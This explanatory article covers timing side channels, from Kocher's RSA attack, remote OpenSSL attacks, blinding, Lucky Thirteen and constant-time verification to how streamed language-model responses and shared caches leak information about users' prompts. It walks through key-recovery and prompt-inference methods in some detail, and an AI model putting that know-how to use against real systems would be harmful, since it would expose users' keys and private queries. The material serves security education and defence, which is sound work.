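# Timing side channels in cryptographic code and in language-model serving

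## Timing side channels and how a language model delivers its answer

A side channel is an unintended signal that carries information about a secret, such as the electricity a chip draws, the radio noise it gives off, or the time it takes to finish a job. Cryptographers began to take timing seriously in 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the duration of private-key operations can reveal the key. They eventually responded with constant-time code, whose timing does not depend on secret data. Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a similar problem. Their customers send them medical questions, contracts and source code over encrypted connections, and the pace of the replies depends partly on what the customer asked.

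### Side channels, covert channels and broken ciphers

Late-night pizza orders near the Pentagon are an everyday example of a side channel. RFE/RL's *Pentagon Pizza Index* describes a half-serious theory that a surge in orders means staff are working through the night and something large is about to happen. In June 2025, nearly every pizza place around the building filled up with orders just before Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites. People who count deliveries have no access to the secret, and neither do the cooks. A surge could as easily mean a budget deadline, though. Side channels often make some explanations more likely than others, but they seldom show which one is correct.

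The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has published a narrow and a broad definition of side channels. The narrow one, in NIST's *Side-Channel Attack*, covers leakage from a physical cryptosystem through timing, power consumption, or electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. The broad one, in NIST's *side channel*, comes from a 2025 report on the security of AI and covers inferring something about a secret from a program's non-functional characteristics, meaning how it runs rather than what it computes. Examples are its execution time and memory use. A chatbot easily fits the broad definition but hardly fits the narrow one, because generating text involves no cryptosystem.

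Someone who uses a side channel studies the machine that runs a cipher, or the traffic the cipher protects, instead of looking for a flaw in the cipher's mathematics or guessing the key. A longer key therefore does not stop information from leaking through timing.

A covert channel relies on the same kind of signal, but the sender produces it on purpose. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. Even if the operating system stops the program from writing files or sending messages, the program can vary how much it computes and reads from disk, and another program running at the same time can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson expected such a channel to be noisy, but pointed out that suitable coding would get the information through as long as the effect on performance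 was not zero. His remedy was to force the program's visible behaviour to follow a pattern set by the customer, even if that slowed the program down. Where this was too inefficient, he suggested limiting how much information the channel could carry.

Lampson applied the word "covert" to any channel not intended for passing information, and some later writers use "covert channel" and "side channel" interchangeably. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a study of processor attacks, separates them by intent. In a covert-channel attack the sender and the receiver are both malicious, while in a side-channel attack the sender is the victim. NIST's definition of a covert channel also requires two cooperating parties. *Time Protection* (2018), a paper on operating systems, describes the victim of a side channel as an unwitting sender and treats a covert channel as the worst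 case for bandwidth because the sender and receiver collude. A company that runs a chatbot does not intend to reveal its customers' questions, so anything its timing reveals is a side-channel leak.

### From prompt to answer

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a token as the smallest unit that a language model processes, which can be a character, a piece of a word or a whole word. To write a paragraph, the model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, adds it to the text and repeats.

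The prompt, the text given to the model, usually contains more than the user typed. It begins with the system prompt, which holds instructions from the company that built the application and which users normally don't see. It also includes earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the user attached or the application looked up. A one-line question can therefore become a prompt of thousands of tokens.

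*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes two stages in answering a prompt, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the entire prompt in parallel. At each layer, it computes sets of numbers called keys and values for every token and stores them for use in processing later tokens. At the end of prefill, it produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, computing keys and values only for the newest token and looking up the stored ones for everything before it. Without this store, called the KV cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

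Prefill is one large block of computation that grows with the length of the prompt. Decode is a long series of small steps, because the model must finish each token before it can start on the next. Interactive services commonly stream the answer, sending it in pieces as the model generates it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole answer before they see any of it.

Streaming gives the customer two things to measure. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token of the answer. It consists mostly of waiting in the server's queue and of prefill. Inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap between one token and the next, and it mostly reflects the pace of decode. For an answer of *N* tokens, Yan and Zhang write the total time as

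$$T = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \text{ITL}_i$$

where ITL*ᵢ* is the wait between token *i* − 1 and token *i*. The sum starts at 2 because TTFT already accounts for the first token. To take invented round numbers, an answer of 301 tokens with a TTFT of half a second and a steady gap of 20 milliseconds takes 0.5 + 300 × 0.02 = 6.5 seconds.

TTFT grows with the length of the prompt and the load on the server, and it shrinks if the server can reuse stored work from an earlier prompt that began with the same text (a prompt cache). The gaps depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. They also depend on the text itself if the provider uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. *N* depends on the length of the answer. A customer who gets the answer in one piece sees only *T*, which combines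 all these effects. With streaming, the customer sees when each piece of the answer arrives and can measure the parts separately.

Real measurements don't match the formula exactly. Times measured by the user include network delay, which varies. Servers process many customers' requests together, so one customer's long prompt can lengthen the gaps between another customer's tokens. One packet may hold several tokens. Some models also produce long reasoning that the provider hides, so the first token the user sees may come long after the first token the model produced.

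### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

The conversation crosses the internet under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures "https" connections. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) is the current specification. The two computers begin with a handshake, in which they agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. They then send everything in encrypted records. An eavesdropper should not be able to read a record, forge one, or get the receiver to accept the same one twice.

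Anyone along the network route can still see when each packet passes and how many bytes it contains. The packet's addresses show which way it is going and, often, which company is at the other end. Encryption adds a roughly fixed number of bytes to each record, so a longer message makes a longer record unless the sender pads the records to hide the difference.

Network engineers call the extraction of information from such patterns traffic analysis. *IP Traffic Flow Security* (2023), from the IETF, which maintains the internet's technical standards, attributes the leak to variations in the shape and timing of the traffic. Rescorla acknowledges that TLS is susceptible to traffic analysis. It is easiest when the set of possible messages is small, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue, but he adds that it still yields usable information in more complicated settings. With a chatbot,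 the difficulty depends largely on what the eavesdropper wants to know. Recovering an answer word for word is hard because a chatbot can write practically anything, so the number of possible texts is enormous. Finding out whether someone is asking about a medical problem or a programming problem is easier because there are only two possibilities.

TLS 1.3 offers padding as a defence against this. An application may pad its records to any length, and it may send records that contain only padding, so that idle periods look the same as active ones. The protocol does neither automatically. Rescorla warns that the time a computer spends processing a record may reveal how much of it was padding, and that robust defences will probably delay packets and increase traffic. Ford, in *Metadata Protection Considerations for TLS Present and Future*, had already complained that TLS 1.3 offered little protection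 against analysis of lengths and timings, and proposed ways to strengthen it. Rescorla leaves applications to prevent leaks that arise in the applications themselves rather than in TLS.

Streaming makes the problem worse. An ordinary web page arrives in a burst or two, and an eavesdropper learns mainly the size of each burst. A streamed answer may arrive as hundreds of small packets, whose spacing reflects how long the model takes at each step.

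Timing and packet size are hard to separate in a recording of this kind. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, classes one attack on speculative decoding as traffic analysis, with timing at most a contributor, because packet sizes and the boundaries between processing steps show how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. A provider that evened out every delay but left packet sizes unchanged would still leak information through those sizes.

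### Who is watching, and for what

Du and colleagues sort the known side channels in chatbots by whether the attacker measures generation speed, the effect of a cache, or the size and timing of packets. The attacker's position matters just as much, and there are two main ones.

A passive observer records the encrypted traffic between a user and a service without altering it. The observer could be a café's Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government agency. They watch a particular victim but cannot read the text, and usually cannot choose what the victim sends. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, published by the security writer Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security in February 2026, collects the abstracts of three studies that include such an attacker. Between them, the researchers inferred the topic of a conversation, the user's language, and which of a set of known messages the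 user had sent.

A probing client sends their own requests to the service and times the replies. Yan and Zhang assume an ordinary paying customer who may open several accounts and sees the full timing of the replies, but has no access to the servers or to anyone else's prompts. Such a client never touches the victim's connection and could be on another continent. They learn about other people through something the service shares between customers, typically a cache. They can also repeat a measurement many times to average out the noise, which a passive observer can seldom do. Padding the records does nothing against a probing client, because they hold the keys to their own connection and can remove the padding.

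The most obvious secret is the user's prompt. Yan and Zhang mention medical questions, legal facts and enterprise documents, and the studies Schneier collected also mention phone numbers and credit card numbers. The system prompt belongs to the company that built the application, which may regard it as a trade secret. The answer needs protecting too, since a reply about chemotherapy reveals a lot about the person who asked for it.

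Hidden reasoning is a less familiar case. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that helps schedule medical appointments and mentions a patient's condition in reasoning the patient never sees. They worry that such text may surface in the output. Response times are more likely to reveal how much the model reasoned than what the reasoning contained, though the amount alone may be informative.

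Timing can also reveal facts that a provider may prefer not to disclose, such as which model it runs or whether its customers share a cache. *Isonomy* (2026), a paper on defending shared caches, cites a study that used cache side channels to uncover hidden dependencies among companies that resell access to language models. Those companies' customers might have liked to know about the dependencies.

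Language-model services may leak information through timing as cryptographic code did, but it is unclear whether the cryptographers' remedy, constant-time code, would work for them. A decryption routine does much the same work on every message, so a programmer can aim for one fixed sequence of steps whatever the key. Constant-time code may still take longer on a longer message, because cryptographers treat message length as public. The length of a chatbot's answer, however, depends on the question, which the user wants to keep private.

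## Why a bounded running time can still reveal a secret

Programmers comparing algorithms and cryptographers mean different things by "constant time", and a fixed upper limit on running time is different from both. When programmers compare algorithms, they use an asymptotic bound, which describes how the work grows as the input grows. Looking up a name in a hash table takes constant time in this sense because, on average, the work stays about the same whether the table holds a thousand names or a million. A fixed worst case is an upper limit for a particular job, such as 16 steps or 20 milliseconds. Cryptographers call code constant-time when its running time does not depend on secrets.

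A program's running time can vary while staying within an asymptotic bound. The wingolog blog post *there are no good constant-time data structures* (2014) relays a stricter test, which requires the best and worst cases to take equally long. Hash tables fail it because some entries take more steps to reach than others. Binary search fails it too, because a processor reads recently used memory faster.

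Running time may vary freely as long as the variation has no relation to the secret, as the beginner's guide Chosen Plaintext points out. BearSSL's *Why Constant-Time Crypto?*, part of the documentation for a cryptographic library, gives the example of the cipher AES-128, which always performs ten rounds. A loop that stops after the tenth round reveals nothing secret, because the number of rounds is public. An upper limit on running time is therefore neither necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it, since the time can still vary with the key below that limit.

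### Counting the steps of an exponentiation

The private-key operations of RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two of the oldest public-key systems, come down to computing

$$R = y^x \bmod n$$

The computer raises a number *y* to a secret power *x* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*. An eavesdropper can find *y*, and *n* is public. Because *x* may be hundreds of digits long, multiplying by *y* repeatedly would take far too long. Square-and-multiply is much faster. It starts with 1 and reads *x* in binary, one bit at a time from the left. At each bit, it multiplies the running result by *y* if the bit is 1, then squares the result whether the bit is 0 or 1. In the version Kocher analysed, the loop also squares after the last bit and ignores the result, so there are exactly as many squarings as bits.

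An 8-bit exponent therefore always needs 8 squarings, but the number of multiplications depends on how many of its bits are 1.

| Exponent | Squarings | Multiplications | Total | 8-bit exponents with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10000001 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| 10101010 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 70 |
| 11111111 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

The routine never needs more than 16 operations, or in general more than twice the number of bits in the exponent. This is a good asymptotic bound, but it doesn't protect the exponent. If every operation took the same time, the running time would reveal the total number of operations, which gives the number of 1s in the exponent, known as its Hamming weight. A total of 10 narrows 256 possible exponents to 28, and a total of 16 leaves only one.

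The Hamming weight reveals little about a key of realistic size. Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) reports that the Hamming weight of a 56-bit DES key reveals about 3.95 bits of information on average. The same calculation for a random 1024-bit exponent gives about 6 bits, leaving the attacker without the other 1018. But operations on large numbers take different amounts of time, and Kocher found a way to use these differences to recover the whole key.

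### Kocher's attack

The attacker needs the victim to perform many exponentiations with the same secret *x* and different values of *y*, and needs to know each *y* and how long each exponentiation took. Someone who eavesdrops on an interactive protocol may be able to record both. The attacker must also know how the victim's software works, to predict how long it takes to multiply any two numbers, since that time varies a little with the numbers.

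The attack recovers the exponent one bit at a time. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can repeat the victim's computation up to that point for every recorded *y* and get the same intermediate number. The next step is a multiplication and a squaring if the next bit is 1, and only a squaring if it is 0. For each possible value of the bit, the attacker predicts how long that step would take for each *y* and subtracts the prediction from the recorded total time. They keep the value that leaves the smaller variance in the remaining times.

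This works because the variances of independent quantities add up. Kocher writes the total time as

$$T = e + \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} t_i$$

where *w* is the number of bits, *tᵢ* is the time for the step at bit *i*, and *e* collects measurement error and other overhead. A correct prediction removes one of the *tᵢ* from every total, and its variance goes with it. A wrong prediction removes nothing real. It subtracts a number unrelated to anything the victim's computer did, which adds variation. To take invented figures, if each of 100 steps contributes a variance of 1, a right guess brings the total down to 99 and a wrong one pushes it up to 101.

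In general, after *b* correct guesses the expected variance is Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b*)Var(*t*). If only the first *c* of the *b* guesses are correct, it is Var(*e*) + (*w* − *b* + 2(*b* − *c*))Var(*t*). (Kocher's paper prints 2*c* in place of 2(*b* − *c*), apparently a slip, since the derivation that follows uses the latter.)

The attacker can detect and correct a wrong guess, because after one wrong bit every later intermediate number is also wrong and the variance stops falling, whatever they guess next. Kocher suggests keeping a list of the most likely candidates and letting the wrong ones fall in rank. The same set of timings works for every bit, and the work grows with the number of bits in the key, not the number of possible keys.

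Kocher tried the idea on RSAREF, a cryptographic toolkit, running on a 120 MHz Pentium under MS-DOS. A million modular multiplications with a 512-bit modulus took 1167.8 microseconds each on average, with a standard deviation of 12.01 microseconds, or about 1 percent of the mean. An exponentiation with a 256-bit exponent needs about 352 of these multiplications. He timed 5,000 such exponentiations, which averaged 0.42 seconds with a standard deviation of 235 microseconds. The attacker is therefore looking for a variation of around 12 microseconds in one step of a calculation whose total time varies by 235 microseconds.

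RSAREF handles two bits at a time, so the exponent has 128 positions, and Kocher left out the first. For 250 timings his formula predicts that the right guess will beat a wrong one with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{250}{2 \times 126}}\right) \approx 0.84$$

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a given point. To check, he split the 5,000 timings into 20 groups of 250 and compared a right and a wrong subtraction at each of the 127 positions. The right one left the smaller variance in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, a rate of 0.885. Twenty groups times 127 positions actually makes 2,540, so two digits may have changed places in the paper. The rate would then be 0.854, which is still slightly better than the prediction.

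At a success rate of 0.885 per guess, an attacker is very unlikely to recover the key, since the chance of getting 127 guesses right in a row is about one in five million. However, the attacker can collect more timings, and with 4,000 of them the formula predicts a success rate above 0.9999 per comparison. It also predicts that guesses become easier as the attacker learns more of the exponent, an advantage the test did not use. But Kocher's measurements were accurate to about a microsecond, and he warned that large measurement errors would require more timings.

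### Why multiplying every time does not help

Kocher warned that performing the multiplication at every bit, and discarding the result when the bit is 0, does not make the code run in constant time. Every 8-bit exponent then takes 16 operations, so an attacker learns nothing from the count, but the time each operation takes still depends on the exponent. The computer next squares the new product if the bit is 1 and the old number if it is 0. These two numbers take slightly different times to square, so the attacker can predict the squaring time under each guess and compare variances as before.

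The repair satisfies an early formal model of timing security, from 2004–2005. In *SoK*, a survey of such models, Brumley (2026) traces this one to smart cards and other small devices. The model assumes that each instruction takes a fixed time, which its designers admitted is not true on some processors.

A method that does the same work for every bit of a secret number can still leak how many bits the number has. In *Remote Timing Attacks are Still Practical* (2011), Brumley and Tuveri attacked the elliptic-curve signature code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. (Billy Bob Brumley, the author of the survey, is not the David Brumley who appears below.) The code used Montgomery's ladder, which performs a fixed sequence of operations for each bit of a secret number that the server draws afresh for every signature. But the loop began at the highest 1 bit in that number, so signatures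 with shorter numbers took less time. The researchers collected enough fast signatures, whose secret numbers they knew were short, to compute a server's private key.

A slide in Brumley's 2025 talk, *Constant-time BIGNUM is bollocks*, shows the running times forming a separate curve for each length from 153 to 159 bits. The talk also lists repeats of the mistake in other software up to 2025. *Minerva* (Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2020) reports recovering a key this way from only 1,200 signatures made by a real library, and from 2,100 made by a smart card.

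### The noise of a busy server

Kocher timed a single program on a machine that ran one program at a time. A web server runs many at once, and its attacker may be several networks away. According to *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003), most people at the time believed that all this activity would hide any difference in decryption time, and that the shortcuts in ordinary RSA software made it immune to timing attacks.

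Brumley and Boneh tested both beliefs on OpenSSL 0.9.7. The server was a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 running Apache. The attacking machine was in another building half a mile away, with three routers and several switches between them. The attack recovered the server's 1024-bit RSA private key with about a million queries over about two hours.

Kocher's method did not work against OpenSSL's RSA code because it requires the attacker to repeat the server's steps. An RSA modulus *N* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, OpenSSL did the exponentiation once modulo *p* and once modulo *q* and then combined the results, and an attacker who knows neither prime cannot repeat those steps. But this shortcut also made the server's timing depend on *p* and *q* themselves, and anyone who learns either prime can work out the private key.

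One source of the leak was Montgomery reduction, a technique for keeping results smaller than *q* without slow division. Its output sometimes comes out too large, and the software then subtracts *q* once more. This is the extra reduction. Werner Schindler had shown that for an input *g* its probability is

$$\Pr[\text{extra reduction}] = \frac{g \bmod q}{2R}$$

where *R* is a fixed power of 2. Suppose *q* were 101. An input of 100 leaves a remainder of 100 and causes many extra reductions, while an input of 102 leaves a remainder of 1 and causes hardly any. A number just below *q* should therefore take longer to decrypt than a number just above it.

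OpenSSL's choice of multiplication routine had the opposite effect. OpenSSL stored large numbers as rows of 32-bit words. It used a fast method, Karatsuba multiplication, for two numbers with the same number of words, and the slower ordinary method for numbers of different lengths. For a value just below *q*, the remainder was about as long as *q*, so OpenSSL used the fast method. For a value just above *q*, the remainder was short, so it used the slow one. In the experiments, extra reductions dominated for roughly the first 32 bits of *q*, and the choice of routine dominated for most of the later bits. Brumley and Boneh looked only at the size of the time difference, so it didn't matter which effect was larger.

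That let them find *q* one bit at a time, much like a binary search. For each bit, they compared the decryption times of two inputs, and a large gap meant that *q* lay between the inputs. They needed only the top 256 of the 512 bits, since an algorithm by Don Coppersmith recovers the rest. The inputs were not valid messages, so the server ended each connection with an error, but it had to decrypt them first.

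The attack on OpenSSL had to detect a difference of about 0.05 percent of the decryption time. For each of 256 bits, it timed 400 neighbouring values for each of two inputs, seven times per value, for a total of 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries. Repeating the same query averages away random delays, and adding up the times for neighbouring inputs makes the difference caused by *q* larger. The neighbours were necessary because OpenSSL read the exponent five bits at a time and multiplied by the input only about 5 times per exponentiation, compared with about 256 for plain square-and-multiply.

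Small changes to the software affected the leak unpredictably. When Brumley and Boneh added six no-op instructions to a test program, the time difference at one bit changed sign. A developer who times a program and finds no leak can't conclude much, because the next minor update may create one.

The experiment only partly answers the noise objection. Brumley and Boneh report no test on a heavily loaded server, and a campus network is steadier than the open internet. They estimated that networks whose delays vary by less than a millisecond are vulnerable. In *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* (2007), Crosby, Riedi and Wallach found that filtering the measurements let an attacker time events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and to about 100 nanoseconds on a local network.

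In *Time and Time Again*, Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) removed the network's variation from the measurement. Many servers put a timestamp on each packet they send, so the difference between the timestamps on a server's acknowledgement of a request and on its response gives the processing time, regardless of how long either packet spent in transit. This method detected differences 5 to 33 times smaller than round-trip timing did, and needed 5 to 50 times fewer requests.

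Noise increases the number of timings an attacker needs, which by Kocher's estimate grows with the square of the noise. An attack may still take more effort than it is worth. BearSSL's author knew of no timing attacks in the wild and suspected that most attackers have easier ways to break into systems. Vanderlinden and colleagues likewise find few reports of timing flaws in popular services, and attribute this partly to how hard the flaws are to exploit and detect.

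### Blinding

One response to these attacks is to make every decryption take equally long. Kocher thought this difficult and proposed something different, which cryptographers call blinding. The server lets the time vary, but on an input the attacker doesn't know. Before decrypting a ciphertext *g*, it draws a random number *r*, multiplies *g* by *rᵉ*, where *e* is the public exponent, and decrypts the product. Since the private exponent *d* undoes *e*,

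$$(g \cdot r^e)^d \equiv g^d \cdot r \pmod N$$

and dividing by *r* gives the right answer.

With a toy key of *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, an unprotected server that receives 4 from an attacker computes 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. A server that uses blinding might draw *r* = 2, multiply 4 by 2³ to get 32, compute 32⁷ mod 33 = 32, and divide by 2 to get 16. If it drew *r* = 5, it would raise 5 to the seventh power and, after dividing by 5 modulo 33, still get 16. The running time now depends on a number the attacker doesn't know, so Kocher's attacker can no longer repeat the victim's steps, and Brumley and Boneh's attacker can no longer make the server exponentiate a number chosen to be close to *q*.

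Brumley and Boneh confirmed that their attack failed against OpenSSL 0.9.7b, the first version with blinding switched on by default. They reported that blinding reduced performance by 2 to 10 percent. They preferred it to two alternatives. One was to use a single multiplication routine and always carry out the extra reduction, but a compiler might delete the dummy reductions because the program never uses their results. The other was to make every decryption take a fixed time, which must be as long as the slowest decryption.

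Blinding needs a good source of random numbers, and it works only where the arithmetic allows the input to be scrambled and the output unscrambled. BearSSL's author also complains that the mathematical arguments for blinding are seldom proofs. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, since nobody knows how to scramble a question at random, have an ordinary model answer the scrambled version, and recover the answer to the original.

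Even when blinding works, it leaves some information in the timing. Kocher pointed out that the average time per operation still depends on the Hamming weight of the exponent. He suggested hiding this too by adding a random multiple of φ(*n*) to the exponent each time, which does not change the result. In *Everlasting ROBOT*, Kario (2023) considers the Hamming weight alone insufficient to recover an RSA key, because known methods for completing a partly known key need consecutive bits.

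Backes and Köpf, in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (2008), were more pessimistic about one design. They simulated a square-and-multiply circuit and calculated how much an attacker learns from timings when the inputs are unknown. The first timing revealed almost half of the information in the key, and enough timings revealed the rest. Blinding only slowed the leak. However, they assumed perfect measurements and extrapolated from small keys, where each timing can reveal a much larger share of the secret. For example, the Hamming weight of an 8-bit key alone reveals about a third of the key's information. Köpf and Smith, in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (2010), proved that blinding does protect a cryptosystem if the designer combines it with bucketing, which rounds running times up to one of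 a few permitted values.

Kario found a more practical weakness in the last step. When the server divides by *r*, the inputs are random but the output is the real plaintext. General-purpose arithmetic libraries don't store leading zeros, so they process a plaintext that begins with many zeros slightly faster. An attacker can gradually decrypt an intercepted message by sending many related ciphertexts and noting which ones decrypt to such numbers. The Marvin attack, as Kario calls it, affected OpenSSL and NSS, the library Firefox uses. wolfSSL leaked through the same step, which surprised its developers, who had switched blinding on by default.

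The timing differences were about 60 nanoseconds in NSS and just under 30 in OpenSSL. OpenSSL's was easier to detect because its response times varied much less. Red Hat, Kario's employer, says in its guide *The Marvin Attack* that the size of a leak affects only how many measurements an attacker needs. The attack lets an attacker decrypt or sign one message at a time but does not reveal the private key. Kario's fix was to make the final multiplication, and the conversion of its result into bytes, constant-time. The exponentiation before it could stay unchanged because it handles only random numbers.

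## What constant-time code promises and what breaks the promise

The main alternative to blinding is constant-time code. Programmers cannot directly control how long a processor takes, so constant-time code depends on the source code, the compiler and the hardware. The source code must avoid certain uses of secret data, the compiler must not reintroduce them, and the processor must take the same time whenever the program does the same things.

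### Comparing two strings

A server that receives a message often checks its authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute. The server computes the correct tag and compares it with the one it received. Both routines below do this for tags of *n* bytes.

```
stops_early(a, b, n):             checks_every_byte(a, b, n):
    for i from 0 to n-1:              diff = 0
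        if a[i] != b[i]:              for i from 0 to n-1:
            return "different"            diff = diff OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
    return "equal"                    return (diff == 0)
```

The routine on the left stops at the first mismatch, so it takes longer to reject a tag whose first two bytes are right than one whose first byte is wrong. An attacker who can measure the difference finds the first byte in at most 256 tries, then does the same for each remaining byte. Forging a 16-byte tag therefore takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries, while blind guessing would take around 2¹²⁸.

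The routine on the right reads every byte. XOR gives 0 when two bytes are equal, and OR keeps every 1 found so far, so `diff` ends at 0 only if all the bytes match. The routine takes the same time whether the first byte or the last byte is wrong. Since the length *n* counts as public, it may still take about twice as long on 32 bytes as on 16.

### The formal definition

*Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a definition that a computer can check. The definition starts with a leakage model *L*, which lists everything an attacker might observe as a program runs. The list always includes the outcome of every branch, a point where the program chooses what to do next. Stricter models add the address of every memory access, since the attacker may share the processor's cache. The strictest also include the size of the operands (the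 input numbers) of instructions such as division, because it can affect how long those instructions take.

The user of a function declares some inputs and outputs public, and everything else is secret. Take any two complete runs *α* and *β* that start with the same public inputs and end with the same public outputs. The program is constant-time if, for every such pair,

$$L(\alpha) = L(\beta)$$

Suppose an attacker sends the tag 7 3 1 5. If the correct tag is 7 3 9 2, the left-hand routine finds two equal bytes and then a mismatch. If the correct tag is 4 3 9 2, it finds a mismatch at the first byte. The public inputs and the answer ("different") are the same in both runs, but the lists of branches differ, so the routine fails the definition. The right-hand routine makes four passes and reads the same addresses in both runs.

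Removing branches that depend on secrets doesn't always make code constant-time. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a function that copies part of a long array, where the lengths are public but the starting position is secret. The obvious version loops over the whole array and copies a byte only if it lies in the wanted part. The number of passes is fixed, but the branch reveals the position. A second version replaces the branch with arithmetic, but its output slot starts advancing only when the copying starts, so the memory addresses it writes to reveal the position. It also advances the slot with a remainder operation, whose running time depends on the operands on some processors. The safe version accesses every output slot for every input byte, so copying 20 bytes out of 1,000 takes 20,000 inner steps, compared with 1,000 passes for the obvious version.

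Length is public in this example because the caller agreed to it. The definition also lets a function treat length as secret, but the function would then have to do as much work for a short input as for the longest one it accepts. Hiding the length would gain little for most encrypted messages, since an eavesdropper can see roughly how long they are anyway.

Constant-time code can branch on a result that depends on a secret if that result will be public anyway. For example, a decryption function in the NaCl library checks the tag first and returns immediately if it is wrong. This branch depends on the secret key, but the protocol will reveal the failure, so returning early leaks nothing more. The function satisfies the definition once the programmer declares the result public.

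The definition constrains branches, addresses and operands, not running time, so it guarantees equal times only if the list *L* includes everything that affects the time on a real machine.

### Proof and measurement

Almeida and colleagues also built ct-verif, a tool that tries to prove the property. It duplicates every variable in the program, so that one run of the new program represents two runs of the original. It assumes that the public inputs match in both copies and lets the secrets differ. Before every branch and memory access, it inserts a check that both copies would do the same thing. If a theorem prover shows that these checks can never fail, no pair of secrets can produce different lists. In the left-hand comparison above, the check before `if a[i] != b[i]` can fail, so ct-verif would reject the routine.

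Because two runs of a constant-time program must follow the same path, the doubled program has only as many paths as the original. For NaCl's SHA-512 code, which is about 20,000 lines in the form that the tool analyses, building the doubled program took 39 seconds and proving it safe took about 4 seconds. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) introduced CT-Prover, which first tracks where secret data can flow and uses heavier methods only when that tracking is inconclusive. On several harder programs, CT-Prover finished in under a second where ct-verif could not reach a result within an hour.

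A constant-time proof covers every possible input, but only for the leaks included in its model. The ct-verif prototype models branches and addresses but not operand sizes. It also checks LLVM code, an intermediate form that the compiler produces before machine code. Almeida and colleagues argued that the last stage of compilation generally preserves branches and addresses, but acknowledged that it may not preserve the properties of operands.

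Measurement needs no model of the hardware, because it times the compiled program on the actual machine. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced dudect, a small tool that runs a function many times on two classes of input and tests whether the running times differ statistically. In a test on a comparison that used `memcmp`, a standard C function, 370,000 measurements gave a *t* statistic of 1,271. This statistic is the difference between the two average times divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a value that large leaves no doubt that the running times differed.

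A clean result from dudect means only that it detected no timing difference for those inputs, on that machine, in that many measurements. CRoCS, a research group at Masaryk University that catalogues such tools, notes that dudect cannot detect two different paths that happen to take equal time. *DALC-CT* (2026) argues that noise limits measurement to violations with large timing effects, and presents a tool that instead compares the instructions a program executes for different secrets. The tool caught every leaky example in its evaluation within a few rounds, but like any test, it can miss a leak that appears only for secrets nobody tried.

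### Lucky Thirteen

Older versions of TLS offered CBC mode, which encrypts in fixed-size blocks and pads each message to fill the last one. The sender computed the authentication tag before encrypting, so the receiver had to decrypt the message and strip the padding before it could check the tag. Serge Vaudenay discovered that an attacker can use the server to decrypt messages if they can tell whether the padding was valid, even though the tag check then fails (ImperialViolet, *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC*, 2013).

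Early servers skipped the tag check when the padding was bad, so their response time revealed whether the padding was valid. The fix was to check the tag either way. But a server that finds bad padding doesn't know where the message ends, so the designers of TLS told it to assume there was no padding. The server then checks a slightly longer message than it would with valid padding. The hash function behind the tag processes data in 64-byte blocks, and a few extra bytes sometimes require one more block. The designers knew about this remaining timing difference and thought it too small to exploit.

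In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson showed that this timing channel could be exploited in OpenSSL and GnuTLS, another TLS library. They named the attack Lucky Thirteen after the 13 bytes of header data that the tag also covers, which happen to put the block boundaries where they help the attacker.

The assumption that length is public was wrong. The server worked out the length from padding it had just decrypted, so the length was secret. The hash function could still have satisfied the formal definition of constant time, with length declared as a public input. OpenSSL's developers fixed the code by making it do the same amount of hashing whatever the padding was.

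Amazon's developers tried looser protections in s2n, the company's TLS library, and had to issue two timing patches soon after its release. Almeida and colleagues report that the second patch addressed a flaw the first had introduced, and that neither code review nor testing had caught the problems. They argue that strict rules are easier to check automatically than lenient ones, such as a requirement that the total time stay within a narrow interval.

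### Compilers that restore the branch

Programmers commonly avoid a secret-dependent branch by using a mask. To choose between *x* and *y* according to a secret bit, they turn the bit into a row of all 1s or all 0s and compute

```
result = (x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)
```

A mask of all 1s gives *x*, and a mask of all 0s gives *y*. The program does the same arithmetic either way. But compilers are designed to produce any machine code that computes the right answer quickly, and languages such as C provide no way to specify that timing matters.

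In *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Lain and colleagues tested how often compilers break constant-time code. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, at seven optimisation levels and for six types of processor. They then ran each program in an emulator with different secret keys and fixed random numbers, so any difference in branches or memory addresses had to come from the key. To isolate the compiler's effect, they tried to filter out leaks already in the source code.

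Of the 5,716 binaries that compiled, 429 (7.5 percent) contained at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4 percent) at least one secret-dependent memory access. The total of 13,341 issues is much less informative, because in one library the same issue appeared more than 100 times in every experiment.

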